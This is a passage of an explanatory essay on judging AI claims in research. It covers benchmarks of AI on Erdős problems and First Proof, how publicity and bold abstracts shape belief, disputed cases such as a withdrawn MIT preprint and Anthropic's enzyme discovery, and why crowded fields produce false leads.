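The 353 statements were all the Erdős statements that volunteers had by then written in Lean for a public collection, including separate parts of the same problem and variants of different strength. Nobody had picked them for their difficulty or interest. The nine resolved statements came from only seven problems. By Adamczewski and Bloom's count, the agent settled four of these seven beyond dispute. The answer to a fifth depends on what "density" means in the question. The other two remain open, because the agent settled two of three parts of one and only a variant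 of the other.

The cost is also easy to misread. If each attempt cost $300, whether or not it succeeded, the whole run cost about $106,000. That is nearly $12,000 per resolved statement, or about $26,000 for each of the four problems that were beyond dispute.

### Why low success rates were a poor guide

In February 2026, Scientific American still wrote that AI was nowhere near solving major open problems. The low success rates seemed to support this, as did the kind of problem AI had solved. Bloom himself had objected to using the site to measure AI progress, partly because many of the solved problems were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques.

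This changed within three months, when Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of problem 1196 and it found a proof. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 60 years. Earlier AI solutions had relied on standard techniques, but this one used an approach that people had not tried and was less than a page long, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026).

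Then, on 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of the best known of all Erdős problems. It concerns n points on a flat surface, and asks how many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured a limit of

n^(1 + C/log log n),

where C is a constant. The second term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the limit is only slightly more than n itself. Mathematicians generally believed this, but the model found arrangements with more pairs, using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant part of mathematics. Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation".

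One example is enough to show that an AI can produce mathematics of this importance, however many failures came before it. We can't work out from that example how often the model succeeds, but the low success rates in January didn't mean that such a result was far off.

A success rate can rise very quickly. Suppose the difficulty of open problems follows a bell curve, and a model solves every problem at least two standard deviations easier than average. It will solve 2.3% of all the problems. A better model that can handle problems one standard deviation harder will solve 16%, and another improvement of the same size will bring the rate to 50%. Nobody has measured the real distribution, and a low rate is equally compatible with very slow progress. A 2% success rate by itself is therefore weak evidence of how many years of work remain.

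A success rate also describes only the models that were used. The hobbyists on Bloom's site used public models, whereas the unit distance result came from one that OpenAI had not released. Once an AI has solved the easy problems, the remaining ones are harder, so even a much better model can have a low success rate.

Even more important results followed. By 2 December 2026, AI or people relying heavily on it had solved dozens of open problems in a few months, according to djbinder's count in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

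### A benchmark of open problems

Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to measure success under fixed conditions. Bloom chose 65 of the 652 problems that were still open on the site in August 2026. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The 65 problems yielded 68 conjectures.

The AI must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It works alone for up to 72 hours, with a budget of $300 and one attempt per conjecture. It has no internet access, but it can search 476,000 mathematics papers from before 2023. A separate program then checks that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture and assumes nothing extra.

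This design deals with four of the five shortcomings directly by fixing the list of problems, making the budget public, giving the AI no human help, and setting every model the same tasks. Using open problems deals with the fifth, contamination, because there was no full solution to memorise. A proof may still be a new arrangement of known ideas, and experts can take a long time to judge how original it is.

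Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures (3%). Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) resolved none.

The researchers' extra attempts with Astra are stronger evidence that it is better than the other four models than the count of two successes against none. Astra resolved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four, each time for less than $300. A model as good as Astra would have been unlikely to miss both, yet the other four models resolved neither. The count alone would be weak evidence, because if Astra and another model were equally good and made 68 attempts each, two successes falling at random would both go to Astra about one time in four.

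The extra attempts had varied settings and often larger budgets, so Adamczewski and Bloom kept them out of the score. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures, including the oldest open problem on the list, which Erdős had posed by 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different total. The first n powers of two have this property, and the largest of them is 2^(n−1). Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture that the largest number in any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n.

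This result doesn't count towards the 3%, although Astra also found it during the main run. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers used a cheaper model's prices, which gave Astra about twice the intended budget. They later recalculated the costs and excluded this solution because it had cost $405. If they had set the limit at $500 from the start, the score would have been at least 3 of 68.

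The costs show how much the failures matter:

| What one counts | Cost per resolved conjecture |
|---|---|
| The two successful attempts in the main run | $218 and $247 |
| All 68 attempts, at up to $300 each | About $10,000 |
| Every attempt, including the extra ones | More than $44,000 |

Someone who saw only the first row would think that solving an important open problem costs very little. The last row is also a misleading guide to the cost of future work, because much of that money was spent on conjectures that Astra never resolved. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of these conjectures, and every attempt failed.

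The benchmark probably understates mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. Bloom also says the selection is personal, with seven problems about Sidon sets.

### The same model at 3% and 70%

First Proof, a project by a group of mathematicians, instead uses problems from its contributors' own research. The contributors have already solved these problems but have never posted the solutions.

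For the first round, in February 2026, the group published ten problems and gave anyone a week to solve them with AI. People sent in large numbers of confident proofs. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, glanced over many of those in circulation and found most of them bogus. There was also some contamination despite the precautions, because one contributor had forgotten about a partial proof in an archived copy of a personal website. Because the call was open, nobody could know how many attempts it took to produce each correct answer.

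The organisers therefore ran the second round themselves. They tested four AI systems, and 30 expert referees graded the proofs without knowing which system had written each one. At least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. The best single model got six or seven right, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

In October the third round used ten new problems, five systems and no human input. First Proof (2026) gives the results:

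| System | Correct answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic team's program built on GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 of 10 | About $2,000 |

This time the referees subtracted points for wrong answers, so a system scored higher by submitting nothing than by submitting a wrong proof. Somebody has to read each wrong proof, and success rates leave out that work.

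GPT-6 Astra scored 70% on the First Proof problems, for less than $4 a problem, and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, with a budget of $300 a problem. The First Proof problems all had known solutions of at most 12 pages, and the referees accepted proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The Erdős problems had remained unsolved for decades, after easier ones had been solved. Neither percentage is the success rate of AI in mathematics, so readers need to know what kind of problems were attempted as well as how many.

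### Asking the companies for their failures

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a new internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, in addition to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. An independent group of mathematicians with the same name, AGMAI, had surveyed colleagues about how AI companies should release such results and received over 600 replies. The survey used the example of OpenAI announcing many results without details.

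AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to state how they chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty their models failed to solve. For each result, it also asks for the model's name, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost. The group would prefer companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

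OpenAI followed part of this advice on 6 October. It released 722 manuscripts in 372 sets of related results and disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That suggests much less human help than Barreto and Price gave in January.

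Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this is only a rough guide to the success rate, because a set can contain several results and OpenAI warned that some of the manuscripts might contain errors. The total also doesn't show how the failures were spread between easy and hard problems, which is why AGMAI had asked about comparable difficulty.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro "thinking". If this covers only the successful attempts, and the failed ones took equally long, it used about 32 hours of such computing for every set of results it released.

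## How publicity shapes what people believe about a result

Anyone can download the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, but few people will. Most people learn about a result from a post or a news story several steps away from the paper, and qualifications can disappear at each step. The bird program of Mara, the doctoral student, could have travelled like this:

| Where the claim appears | Wording | What readers no longer learn |
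|---|---|---|
| Abstract | "A zoomed view raises accuracy on the bird benchmark from 80.0% to 81.4%" | Mara copied the baseline's score and ran no ablation |
| Press release | "New program studies birds the way experts do" | The gain was 1.4 points on one benchmark |
| A colleague's post | "AI that sees birds like an expert!" | "The way experts do" referred only to the zoom |
| Newspaper | "AI now identifies birds as well as ornithologists" | Nobody tested any ornithologists |

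Each writer in this chain shortened the previous version a little, without inventing any numbers. In the Erdős posts of October 2025, "listed as open" became "previously unsolved" in much the same way.

### Press releases and news stories

Researchers have measured this process best in health news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article. They ranked claims about causes on a seven-step scale, with "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" well below "drinking wine increases cancer risk".

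| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the release did | News stories that had it, if the release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Applying animal or cell research to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of an exaggerated story after an exaggerated press release by the odds after an accurate one. Most of the exaggeration was already in the press releases, though people usually suspect journalists of introducing it. Scientists normally approve these releases, so Sumner and colleagues placed most of the responsibility on the scientists. The true rates of exaggeration are probably higher, because the study judged accuracy against the journal articles, and some of those exaggerate too.

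This doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated stories. If a mouse study has an obvious human angle, the press officer and the journalist might each exaggerate it independently. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) later tested for a causal effect in *Claims of causality in health news* by randomly assigning 312 draft press releases from nine press offices to different treatments. Some received suggested edits that brought the headline and main claim into line with the evidence. These releases led to news headlines that matched the evidence 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the other releases. The effect is small partly because press offices could ignore the suggestions. When the release did match the evidence, 60% of news headlines matched it too, compared with 32% for the rest, but this comparison was not randomized.

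Exaggeration also seems to bring little extra coverage. In the 2011 sample, 59% of releases with exaggerated advice made the news, compared with 52% of the others. The gaps for the other two kinds of exaggeration were also about 7 points. All three gaps could be due to chance, though the sample was too small to rule out gaps as large as 20 points. In the experiment, 55% of releases made the news with or without the suggested edits to headlines and claims.

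Press offices may have become more careful about causal claims after an academic study of health news came out. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of releases overstating such claims fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015. The margins of error overlap, so the drop could be a natural fluctuation.

### Measuring how boldly researchers write

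In machine learning, the bold wording often starts in the paper itself. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) argues that researchers are a major source of AI hype, defined as claims unsupported by sound experiments or theory. One example is a DeepMind paper that described its Go-playing program as "superhuman" and working "without human knowledge". Thais objects that people who understood Go designed the program. That is a fair objection to "without human knowledge", but the program did play Go better than any human.

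This example shows why hype is hard to measure. A bold abstract may exaggerate, or it may accurately describe a strong result. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, separated the two by comparing different abstracts for the same results. (They are not the Qiu and colleagues who studied optimizers.) They took 8,485 papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2017 and 2025, and proceeded as follows:

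1. A language model extracted the methods, experiments and results from each paper and left out the narrative.
2. Playing 30 different characters, a language model wrote 30 new abstracts from this material, each about as long as the original. The characters included an "overly cautious statistician", a "sleep-deprived PhD student" and well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton.
3. For every pair of characters, GPT-4o compared their abstracts for 20 papers and chose the one with the stronger claims. These 8,700 comparisons placed the characters on a scale.
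4. GPT-4o then compared each paper's real abstract with its 30 rewritten versions, which took another 254,550 comparisons.

They turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Chatbot Arena also uses to rate chatbots. If abstracts A and B have strengths π_A and π_B, then

P(A is judged bolder than B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B),

and an abstract's score is log π. An abstract that scores one point higher than another will therefore win about 73% of their comparisons. An abstract that beat all 30 rewritten versions would get an infinite score, so the researchers used a statistical adjustment that pulls extreme scores towards the middle.

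According to MIDAS's *Measuring AI Hype*, Qiu had first tried simpler methods. A language model asked to rate exaggeration out of ten gave most papers a two or three. It was also asked to write in a series of styles that moved gradually from cautious to promotional, but it could write only the extremes, not the steps between them. It was much better at imitating particular kinds of people.

The choice of characters made little difference. When Qiu and colleagues split the 30 characters at random into two groups of 15 and scored every paper with each group, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.89. They also asked 42 people with computer science degrees to judge 69 pairs of abstracts, and the majority agreed with GPT-4o on 61 pairs (88.4%). Only 24 of the 69 pairs included a real abstract, so there is less evidence for the comparisons that matter most. The check also did not test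 whether any claim was false. A high score means only that an abstract is bolder than most versions a language model would write from the same results.

### The rise after 2023

Average boldness fell slightly from 2018 to 2022 and rose sharply after 2023. Qiu and colleagues conclude that language models used as writing aids "largely" drove the increase. They divided 2,000 abstracts from 2024 and 2025 into ten groups by boldness and used an existing statistical method to estimate what share of each group's text came from language models. The estimate was 9.0% for the most cautious group and 20.9% for the boldest. To check that the method doesn't mistake bold writing for machine writing, they also applied it to abstracts from 2017 to 2023, where the estimate was below 1% in every group.

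This is good evidence that language models contributed, but "largely" is doubtful. The group averages imply that the mean score rose by about 0.4 points between 2017–2023 and 2024–2025, and that language models wrote about 15% of the recent text. To cause the whole rise, that 15% would have to be about 2.7 points bolder than the older abstracts. Only 5 of the 30 characters wrote that boldly. The average character was about 1 point bolder, which would explain 0.15 points, or a little over a third of the rise. The calculation is rough, and the method may miss text that a language model only edited. Still, some of the rise may come from researchers themselves making bolder claims as competition for attention has grown.

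### Citations, news coverage and reviewers' scores

Bolder abstracts received more attention. Among papers with the same average reviewer score, subfield and year, one extra point of boldness was associated with about 25 more citations, 3 more mentions in news outlets and blogs, and 2 to 3 more posts on Twitter. One extra point from the reviewers was associated with about 89 more citations. Boldness had almost no correlation with the reviewers' scores (−0.015).

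The data cannot establish that hype fools the public or that it fails to fool experts. Researchers at famous laboratories may write more boldly and also get more citations because they are famous, and the analysis did not control for that. Some bold abstracts may describe important work that the reviewers underrated. Citations are also spread very unevenly across papers, so a few papers with thousands of them can strongly affect an average.

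The lack of a link between an abstract's style and reviewers' scores also has more than one possible explanation. Reviewers read the whole paper, so the abstract's style may not affect them. Or boldness may impress reviewers, but authors with weak results may write more boldly to compensate, and the two effects could cancel out. An experiment that gave reviewers the same paper with different abstracts could settle this.

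A newspaper strike provides better evidence that publicity itself increases citations. In 1991, Phillips and colleagues reported that medical articles covered by *The New York Times* received about 73% more citations in the following year than comparable articles it had not covered. During a strike in 1978, the newspaper's staff still chose articles to write about, but the paper did not reach readers, and those articles received no extra citations. The journalists therefore had not merely picked articles that scientists would have cited anyway.

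### The materials preprint that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a preprint called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had given an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 of its scientists, in random order. With the tool, they reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and product innovation rose by 17%. The best scientists reportedly gained the most, but 82% of all the scientists said they were less satisfied with their work.

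The study seemed to answer an important question with an unusually strong method. Two of MIT's most prominent economists, David Autor and Daron Acemoglu, praised it in *The Wall Street Journal*. Acemoglu had just shared a Nobel Prize, and Autor said, "I was floored." Other publications repeated the percentages, and people began using them to forecast how AI would affect science.

In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked Autor and Acemoglu how the tool worked, and how a laboratory could have made such gains without people in the area knowing about it. The two economists could not resolve the doubts and took them to MIT, which carried out a confidential review. In May MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", asked for the preprint to be withdrawn, and said that the author was no longer at the university.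 MIT cited privacy law and did not disclose the review's findings, so outsiders still don't know exactly what was wrong.

The checks that expose most weak machine learning papers, such as stronger baselines and more seeds, would not have helped here because they can't make up for unreliable data. The preprint did not name the company, so readers had no way to ask it whether the experiment had taken place. The economists' praise was good evidence that the design and analysis looked sound, but weak evidence about the data. News stories quoted the praise beside the percentages, which made it easy to mistake praise for the design and analysis for evidence that the data were reliable.

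The preprint's withdrawal removes one piece of evidence that AI speeds up materials research. Anyone who raised their estimate of AI's effect because of the preprint should return to what they thought before, but it would be a mistake to count the withdrawal as evidence against AI in science.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

The enzyme system is a different case because the basic finding appears to be real. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI, Claude, had found an unusual system in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The system has three parts: a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a neighbouring gene of unknown purpose, and a row of evenly spaced repeats. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, also has a row of repeats. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse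 transcriptases.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. They found about 200,000 groups of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to the scientists. While reading the raw DNA beside an odd enzyme, one agent noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it checked how many repeats there were, whether any known system matched, and what earlier papers had described.

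Anthropic's scientists showed in laboratory tests that the phage's DNA repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The scientists had not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it does anything with these RNAs. The system also lacks the *cas* genes, which are found beside CRISPR repeats and encode the proteins that carry out CRISPR's functions.

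The preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, already credits the discovery to AI in its title, and some of the news coverage was more cautious. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) used similar language, but its summary added that the function was still unknown. Reuters used a weaker verb in the story that ran as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026). Many journalists also reported that the function was unknown. Bassi (2026), in the *Smithsonian* article *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, said in the introduction that nobody knew what the system does, but also called the work "a major advancement" because the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own".

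Biologists objected to both the word "discovery" and the claim of independence. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a biologist's widely shared post, endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly. The post argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The agents had also found a new pattern around a known type of enzyme, not a new DNA sequence. Other experts were more impressed. Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery (Zhang Mengran, 2026, *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, "AI agents autonomously discover unknown enzyme system").

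Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, raised a more serious problem when he asked whether Claude had reached its result by its own reasoning or partly from his team's work. *The New York Times* covered the matter in a story reprinted as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that Mestre's team had worked on this system and related molecules for four years without publishing, and had regularly used Anthropic's models for three of them. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude was not trained on what users had typed, and that its molecular biologists had no access to such records. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* says Mestre decided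 to stop using Claude anyway.

The public evidence supports some of the claims better than others. The repeats exist, and laboratory tests show that they produce RNA. If the Copenhagen team found the same system separately, the finding is more credible but less novel. The record of the agent noticing the repeats in raw DNA supports Anthropic's account, since a model can recognise a repeating sequence without having heard of Mestre's work. But the record comes from Anthropic, and the company's scientists chose the enzyme family and the database, and picked ART out of 19 reports. Nothing yet supports the hope, encouraged by comparisons with CRISPR, that ART will become a useful tool. A reader could accept that the repeats exist and produce RNA, keep an open mind about how independently Claude worked, and wait for experiments on whether ART is useful.

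### Whether corrections catch up

Zhang Mengran's article, which appeared in China on 28 September, did not mention Mestre's claim, published in *The New York Times* the day before. A few days' delay does little harm, but corrections can go unnoticed for much longer.

In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations of about 140 published studies that three large projects had repeated in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Papers that failed to replicate had, on average, about 153 more citations than papers that replicated. The gap did not change after the failures became public, and only 12% of the citations of failed findings after that point acknowledged the failure.

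These figures don't show that citations make a paper unreliable, or that a much-cited paper is probably wrong. Surprising results attract citations, and they are also less likely to be true. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. The averages come from a fairly small number of papers, some of them very famous. But Paul von Hippel's separate analysis of psychology studies (2022) also found that a failed replication reduced later citations by only 5 to 9%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

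Machine learning may correct mistaken claims somewhat better than fields that experiment on people, because rerunning a program usually costs less than repeating such an experiment, and a higher score on a public leaderboard quickly makes an old claim irrelevant. But beating an old result doesn't show that the explanation for it was wrong. For example, researchers kept repeating the original explanation for batch normalization because the method itself worked.

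### The case for publicity

Publicity also attracts people who can find mistakes. HRM, the small puzzle-solving network, drew millions of views online, and ARC Prize tested it within weeks. Outsiders started rerunning Sakana's GPU programs as soon as the company advertised speedups of more than 100-fold. Mestre's claim reached *The New York Times* four days after Anthropic's announcement, and the materials preprint drew its first serious challenge about two months after it appeared. An obscure paper with the same faults might never have been retested, since few researchers spend weeks checking a result nobody uses.

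These examples are a biased sample because they include only claims where somebody found a problem. Nobody knows how many equally famous claims are wrong and still unchallenged. Attention can also lead critics to overcorrect. In 2024, Thais listed claims that language models can reason as examples of hype. Those claims may have gone beyond the evidence at the time, but AI systems have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

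Publicity helps most when outsiders have something to test. ARC Prize could run HRM and swap out its parts, and programmers could time the kernels Sakana released. The materials preprint, however, offered only a description of an unnamed company. Thousands of people read it, but to get it checked, someone had to approach two professors privately. A university with the power to ask for the data then reviewed it for several months.

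## Whether a faster field is a less reliable one

Machine learning has become faster and more crowded since 2018, when Sculley and colleagues worried that rigour had not kept up with the pace of results. The best-known argument that crowding makes a field less reliable comes from medicine. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) calculated how the reliability of a finding depends on the number of teams looking for it, and concluded that the "hotter" a field is, the less likely its findings are to be true.

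### The arithmetic of crowded fields

Suppose the researchers in a field test many ideas, some true and some false. The calculation needs four quantities:

- R, the prior odds, is the number of true ideas divided by the number of false ones.
- β is the chance that a test of a true idea misses it, so the test's power is 1 − β.
- α, the false positive rate, is the chance that a test of a false idea comes out positive.
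- n is the number of teams that test each idea independently.

A true idea goes unnoticed only if all n teams miss it, which has probability β^n. A false idea gets no support only if every team correctly finds nothing, which has probability (1 − α)^n. Among the ideas with at least one positive result, the share that are true is therefore

share true = R(1 − β^n) / (R(1 − β^n) + 1 − (1 − α)^n).

Take 100 ideas, 20 of them true, so that R = 0.25. With 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, the results are:

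| Teams testing each idea | True ideas with a positive result | False ideas with a positive result | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 19 | 8 | 71% |
| 5 | 20 | 18 | 52% |
| 10 | 20 | 32 | 38% |

Ten times as much work finds four more true ideas and 28 more false ones.

The individual results are no less reliable than before, though. Ten teams produce 160 positive results for the true ideas (20 × 10 × 0.8) and 40 for the false ones (80 × 10 × 0.05), so a positive result picked at random is still right 80% of the time. The figure of 38% applies only to a reader who accepts every idea with at least one positive result and never hears from the teams that found nothing; 38% of the ideas that reader accepts are true. This is reporting bias across a whole field, and it can happen even if each team describes its work honestly.

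If the failures are public, the problem nearly disappears. In the same example, 96% of the ideas with at least three positive results out of ten are true. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed more generally that replication raises the share of findings that are true. They also cited a genetics survey of 166 reported links between gene variants and common diseases that researchers had studied three or more times, of which only six replicated consistently.

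Competition can also make the individual results worse. Ioannidis used u for the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that bias turns into positive findings. For a single team,

share true = R(1 − β + uβ) / (R(1 − β + uβ) + α + u(1 − α)).

If bias affects a fifth of the failed analyses (u = 0.2), the share in the example falls from 80% to 47% with only one team at work. That is almost as large a drop as ten competing teams cause. Ioannidis expected more bias in fields where methods are still experimental and researchers report only their best results, and gave artificial intelligence as an example.

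The claim in the paper's title is disputed. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that false claims are more common than many suspect, but called the proof partly circular because the model treats even good studies as weak evidence. Ioannidis (2007) pointed out in a reply with the same title that the equations work with any significance threshold. The dispute matters less for the effect of crowding, because adding teams lowers the share of true ideas whatever the prior odds, as long as a test is more likely to come out positive for a true idea than for a false one.

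### Assumptions that fit machine learning badly

In the model, an idea is either true or false, a simplification that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) examines. In machine learning, most changes to a method have some effect, and researchers disagree about its size. The Muon optimizer, for example, trains models faster than AdamW, but by less than some papers reported. A count of true and false claims would have to classify those papers' claims about Muon as one or the other.

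The model also assumes that the teams' errors are independent, but machine learning teams often use the same starting models, test questions and evaluation code. Several groups reported gains on MATH-500 with Qwen models that had probably seen the questions, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than the same number of independent experiments. The 96% figure for three positive results does not apply there.

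The false positive rate is higher than 5% for many papers, because they include no significance test and report only that the new method scored higher. If researchers run two equally good methods once each, the new one will score higher half the time. If they compare the best of ten runs of the new method with a single run of the old one, the new one will score higher ten times out of eleven.

Finally, the model doesn't cover what happens after publication. In machine learning, other people may download the program the same week and find out whether it works for them. This difference should make the field more reliable than the model predicts, while the missing significance tests should make it less so, and the formula therefore can't be used to estimate how many machine learning papers are wrong. It does explain how a crowded field can produce many false leads even when each team is careful.

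### A test on yeast proteins

In *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research*, Pfeiffer and Hoffmann (2009) tested the prediction on reports of interactions between yeast proteins. These reports came from many small experiments, in which biologists had studied some proteins far more than others. Newer laboratory methods provided an outside check because they test nearly all pairs of proteins at once. These methods produce many errors of their own, but a protein's popularity does not affect them, so they allow a fair comparison between popular and obscure proteins.

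A text-mining program collected more than 60,000 published statements about some 30,000 interactions. The newer methods confirmed about 17% of the statements, compared with less than 1% for random pairs. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann then fitted the equation

ln(w / (1 − w)) = a + b ln(P₁P₂),

where w is the probability that the newer methods confirm a claim, and P₁ and P₂ measure how often the two proteins appear in the literature. For individual statements, b was −0.02. For interactions that somebody had reported at least once, b was −0.20. So if both proteins are ten times as popular, the odds of confirmation fall by about 9% for a single statement, but by about 60% for an interaction with at least one report behind it.

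In the worked example with ten teams, crowding similarly left the reliability of a single positive result at 80% but sharply reduced the share of supported ideas that were true. The small decline for single statements could reflect the extra bias that Ioannidis expected from competition.

Here too, interactions that appeared more often in the literature were more likely to be confirmed. The newer methods confirmed 8% of those that appeared fewer than three times and up to 40% of those that appeared more than 50 times.

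Some of the unconfirmed interactions may be real. Popular proteins probably have many minor partners that they meet only under special conditions, which the newer methods would miss. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann acknowledge this but consider the overall drop of about 50% in confirmation for popular proteins too large to ignore. Their study is good evidence that the effect occurs in actual research and not only in the formula, though we can't infer much about its size in machine learning from its size in yeast biology.

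### How careless methods can spread

Speed might also change how researchers work. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories whose success depends on how much they publish. Nobody in the simulation cheats. One new idea in ten is true, and a laboratory detects a true idea with probability W = 0.8. Its effort e, on a scale from 1 to 100, determines its false positive rate α and the probability h that it starts a study at each step:

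α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

Only positive results about new ideas can be published. At each step an old laboratory closes, and one of the most successful laboratories founds a new one that copies its methods with small random changes.

The equations show why effort falls:

| Effort | False positive rate | Publishable results per 100 steps | Share of them false |
|---|---|---|---|
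| 75 (the starting value) | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 1 (the minimum) | 67% | 68 | 88% |

In the simulation, laboratories that took no care published almost nine times as much as careful ones, so they founded more new laboratories. Average effort fell over time and false discoveries increased, although no laboratory ever decided to take less care.

Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly, because some careless laboratories always escaped being checked and had the most descendants.

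The simulation contained a mistake, which was found when an independent programmer rebuilt it from the published description without looking at the original code (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023, *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*). In the original program, laboratories kept replicating at their initial rate even when it should have changed. With this fixed, replication became so common that for a time laboratories did almost nothing else, because careless replications were easy to publish. Later, careless new work brought even greater rewards and took over again. The main conclusion survived, but the error had gone uncorrected for more than six years, and Kohrt and colleagues doubt that reading the code alone would have revealed it.

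A simulation can show that such a process is possible, but not that it has happened. Smaldino and McElreath offer some empirical evidence from 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and that chance had not improved in fifty years despite repeated warnings.

The same incentive exists in machine learning, where tuning a baseline properly takes weeks and makes the paper's result look smaller. But a machine learning group can build its reputation on a program that thousands of people run, while the simulated laboratories gain nothing when other people use their methods. Publishing failures would also change the incentives. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens argue in *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (2019) that open research practices and a different way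 of awarding grants can slow the spread of careless methods.

### Strain on reviewers and readers

Submissions to the main machine learning conferences have grown very quickly, according to counts collected by Ellington and colleagues. ICLR received 11,603 papers for its 2025 meeting and 19,525 for 2026, an increase of 68% in one year. NeurIPS received 9,467 in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. At four reviews per paper, ICLR 2026 needed about 78,000 reviews, 32,000 more than the year before. Authors now compete with more papers for attention, and Qiu and colleagues found that abstracts have become bolder since 2023.

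NeurIPS has twice measured how consistent its reviewing is by sending some papers to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, so each rejected about half of those the other had accepted. Two committees choosing at random would have disagreed about roughly 35%, so acceptance carried some information about a paper, but not a lot.

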